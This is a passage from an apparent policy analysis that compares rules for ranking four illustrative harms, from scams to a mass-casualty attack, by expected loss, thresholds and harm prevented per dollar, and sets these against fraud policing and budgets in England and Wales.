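CERT/CC gives automation less weight in its example for software makers, *Prioritizing Patch Creation*. Once attackers are exploiting a flaw, rating it efficient rather than laborious never changes its priority. Rating it super effective raises its priority only if the risk to public safety is minimal, because any greater risk already puts the flaw in the top category. CERT/CC accepts that two teams may label the same combination differently, provided each records its choice and applies it consistently.

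### Four rules for harms A to D

Each of four common rules ranks the four illustrative harms in a different order. The first three rules need only the figures already given.

| Rule | A. Scams | B. Executive impersonation | C. Fault in a model | D. Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | 1st ($1.2 billion) | 2nd ($1 billion) | 3rd ($400 million) | 4th ($100 million) |
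| Single incident above $1 billion or 50 deaths | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worst single incident | 4th ($600) | 3rd ($5 million) | 2nd ($20 billion) | 1st (100,000 deaths) |

Ranking the harms by worst case reverses their order by expected loss. It also ignores probability, so D would stay first even if its yearly chance were one in a billion.

The threshold in the second row uses the figures from California's SB 53 but not the law's list of conduct, which would exclude an ordinary version of C. Like AI developers' thresholds, it only separates harms that count from harms that don't, so it cannot show whether C or D should come first, or what to do about A and B.

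The fourth rule compares what money can achieve:

harm prevented per dollar = expected annual harm × share the control prevents ÷ annual cost of the control

This needs a control for each harm, with a cost and an effect. The figures below are invented.

| Harm | Control | Annual cost | Share prevented | Harm prevented | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Banks hold suspicious payments for a day | $60 million | 20% | $240 million | $4 |
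| B | 20,000 firms confirm large payments by phone | $50 million | 50% | $500 million | $10 |
| C | 10,000 firms keep a backup system | $120 million | 90% | $360 million | $3 |
| D | Suppliers screen orders for dangerous materials | $20 million | 50% | $50 million | $2.50 |

B now ranks first, although A does more damage, because calling a known number is a cheap way to stop a $5 million theft. All four controls prevent more harm than they cost, so a government with $250 million could fund them all. It would need a ranking only if it had less money.

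In practice, estimates of what a control prevents are often weak. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) describes Operation Callback, a campaign against courier fraud that London's Metropolitan Police ran from February to April 2025. In courier fraud, criminals typically pose as police or bank staff and send someone to collect the victim's money or card. Officers handed out 115,000 leaflets, gave 40 talks and installed 50 devices that block calls. In the three boroughs they focused on, frauds that caused a loss fell by 50% and the money lost fell by 67%.

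The return on the leaflets and talks may be smaller than it looks. The police chose places where fraud was high, and unusually high figures often fall without any help. The thieves may also have moved to other boroughs. A fair test would pick some high-fraud areas at random for the campaign and compare them with the others.

### Changing one input at a time

If D's yearly chance were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, its expected loss would be $1 billion, the same as B's. Screening orders would then prevent $25 of harm per dollar spent, and D would move from last to first under the fourth rule. It would overtake A at a chance of about 1 in 6,250 and B at 1 in 2,500. Nobody can estimate the chance of such an attack precisely enough to say whether it is above or below those figures.

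If one group ran all the scams and a court treated them as a single campaign, A would pass the legal threshold along with C and D.

How well a control works can matter as much as the size of the harm. If firms often skipped the phone call, so that it prevented only 10% of the losses in B, each dollar spent on it would save $2, and B would drop from first to last.

The ranking also depends on who is spending the money. An AI developer can prevent only the part of A that AI adds. If that part is a tenth of A, a developer's $60 million safeguard that stopped a fifth of the AI-added harm would save 40 cents per dollar spent. Banks save $4 per dollar when they spend the same amount. A developer and a bank regulator could therefore agree on every fact about A and still rank it differently.

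Publishing the values at which the order changes lets a reader who thinks the chance of D is 1 in 2,000 see that B should no longer be first, without redoing the whole analysis.

### One list or two budgets

Suppose a government has $200 million a year for all four harms. It could put every control on one list and fund those that prevent the most harm per dollar. Or it could split the money in advance, with $160 million for the frequent harms, A and B, and $40 million for possible disasters, C and D. The disaster budget would go to the worst case first.

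The comparison depends on two more assumptions. The first is that the number of firms protected in C is proportional to the money spent, so half the money protects half the firms. The second is that each dollar spent on A beyond the first $60 million prevents only $1.50 of harm, because banks have already stopped the easiest cases.

| | One list | Two budgets |
|---|---|---|
| B. Phone checks | $50 million | $50 million |
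| A. Payment holds | $60 million | $110 million |
| C. Backup systems | $90 million | $20 million |
| D. Screening of orders | $0 | $20 million |
| Expected harm prevented | $1.01 billion | $925 million |

The single list prevents $85 million more harm than the plan with two budgets. Because money can't move between the budgets, that plan spends $50 million on extra payment holds, which prevent $1.50 of harm per dollar, when backup systems would have prevented $3 per dollar. Spending all $200 million on A because it has the largest expected loss would prevent only $450 million of harm, far less than either plan.

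The main reason to keep two budgets is uncertainty about how likely D is. The estimate is 1 in 10,000, and the single list, which gives D nothing, prevents more harm as long as the true chance is below about 1 in 3,700. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the two budgets prevent about $1.38 billion of harm a year and the single list prevents $1.01 billion. If it is 1 in 100,000, the two budgets prevent $130 million less than the single list. A government that reserves money for D accepts a fairly small loss in case its estimate is too low.

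Separate budgets also keep work on each kind of harm from losing resources to the other. Scams produce complaints every day, so a manager whom ministers judge on this year's results will be tempted to take money from work on a danger that has never occurred. After a disaster, the fraud team may instead lose staff to the effort to prevent a repeat.

Evidence also builds up at different speeds. Banks can test a payment hold and see within a few months whether losses fall, while screening for D could run for decades without anyone learning whether it had prevented anything. If officials rank all controls on one list, they will tend to favor those with measured results over those they can assess only by argument.

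The drawback is that somebody still has to decide how large each budget should be. That decision ranks frequent harms against disasters, and officials may copy it from last year without checking it. Harms that are both frequent and severe can also be left out of both budgets. Investment fraud that costs thousands of people $145,000 each does not look like either a large number of small thefts or a disaster, so each team could reasonably expect the other to fund the work on it.

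Officials can manage both problems by comparing the budgets regularly. In the example, the last dollar in the first budget prevents $1.50 of harm and the last dollar in the second prevents $3. Unless the government wants to pay extra for protection against disasters, that gap is a reason to move some money from the first budget to the second.

### Fraud and the police in England and Wales

Crime budgets in England and Wales show how far out of proportion spending can become to the volume of harm. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* estimates that fraud made up 46% of headline crimes in the year to June 2026 (4.5 million of 9.7 million). The Home Office put the share at 31% in the year to September 2016.

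Few police employees work on fraud. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports an analysis of official data by the law firm Forbes Solicitors, which counted the equivalent of 1,970 full-time staff in economic crime roles and about 1,290 in cybercrime. The police workforce was 235,773 in March 2025 (Home Office, *Police workforce, England and Wales*, 2026), so about 0.8% of staff worked in economic crime, or 1.4% including cybercrime. These shares are approximate because the Home Office records each officer under one main role, and some officers in other teams also handle fraud.

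Other estimates are similarly low. In *Police failing to deal with rising fraud 'epidemic', report finds*, The Independent reported a parliamentary committee's earlier finding that fraud received 2% of police funding. National Technology's *Police Foundation calls for revamp of UK fraud strategy* cites a figure of under 1% for fraud, economic crime and cybercrime together.

Recorded fraud and computer misuse offences rose by 88% over five years, while specialist staff grew by 31%, so each staff member now has 448 offences a year, up from 311. These cases take 626 days on average to reach a charge, compared with 80 days for all crimes. The Police Foundation reports that the police consider only 3.5% of reported frauds suitable for investigation. In the year to March 2024, about one report in 330 ended with a charge, according to figures in The Independent.

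The gap between 46% and 0.8% exaggerates the problem, because fraud's share would be smaller on a severity scale such as the Cambridge Crime Harm Index. But even if fraud made up only 10% of the harm, its 0.8% share of police staff would be less than a tenth of that.

Spending a small share of police resources on fraud could still be the right choice. Over two-thirds of frauds have an international element, and detectives cannot easily arrest a gang abroad. In the Police Foundation's 2025 survey, 67% of police workers thought businesses such as banks and online platforms had the most responsibility for reducing fraud. If a pound spent on payment checks prevents more harm than a pound spent on detectives, the money should go to payment checks.

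There is little sign that police forces reached the present division by making that comparison. *Beyond resources*, an interview study of 24 experienced officers, found that they often cited limited resources and complex cases. But they also tended to see fraud as low in harm, unappealing to investigate, and less legitimate police work than violent crime. The study is too small to show how common these views are. Forces did, however, find people for another priority after the government promised more neighborhood policing. The number of officers in those roles rose by 3,814 in the year to March 2026, an increase larger than the total number of economic crime and cybercrime staff.

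The government's 2026 strategy commits more than £250 million to fighting fraud over three years. That is about £83 million a year, or 0.6% of the £14.4 billion the government estimates fraud costs England and Wales annually. The total includes £31 million for an Online Crime Centre, where police, banks and technology companies will share data to block calls, freeze accounts and take down websites. Shutting down a phone number or website that thousands of scams share can prevent many small losses at once, so the center is better suited to harm A than a detective investigating one complaint.

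The strategy also favors prosecution for the frauds that do the most harm, and suggests that civil action will often work better against high-volume fraud where the evidence is too thin to prosecute. Both kinds of fraud cause large losses. About 75,000 frauds in the year to March 2024 cost the victim £10,000 or more, a total of at least £750 million. If the other 2.4 million or so people who lost money lost £300 each, their losses came to about £730 million.

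Civil action can work for small sums. One online retailer sued customers who had made fraudulent returns and collected £271,000 from 438 of them, about £620 each, which is close to the loss per victim in harm A. But the retailer knew who its customers were. A person who has paid a fake road toll usually doesn't know whom to sue, so victims could take few of the gangs in harm A to civil court unless the police or the banks identified them first.

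### Signs of a mistaken ranking

CERT/CC's *SSVC* recommends that the managers responsible for a risk set the ranking policy themselves, instead of leaving technical staff to guess what they want. It also suggests reviewing the policy regularly and asking whether it has led to any decisions people later regretted. Such a review can look for the following errors.

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
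| Choosing a unit that favors one harm | The order changes when someone groups the same losses by gang instead of by victim |
| Counting harm that would have happened without AI | The estimate has no baseline |
| Increasing the number of attempts and holding everything else fixed | The forecast needs more victims, or more bank accounts for the stolen money, than exist |
| Trusting a short record of losses | One new case changes the average by half or more |
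| Relying on one severity scale | A second scale reverses the order |
| Giving disasters extra weight twice | The analyst raises both the probability and the weight for the same reason |
| Doing arithmetic with labels | Someone averages "low" and "high", or multiplies their scores |
| Ranking by size alone | The list gives no control or cost for any harm |
| Letting complaints set the budget | Harms that victims rarely notice or report get no money |
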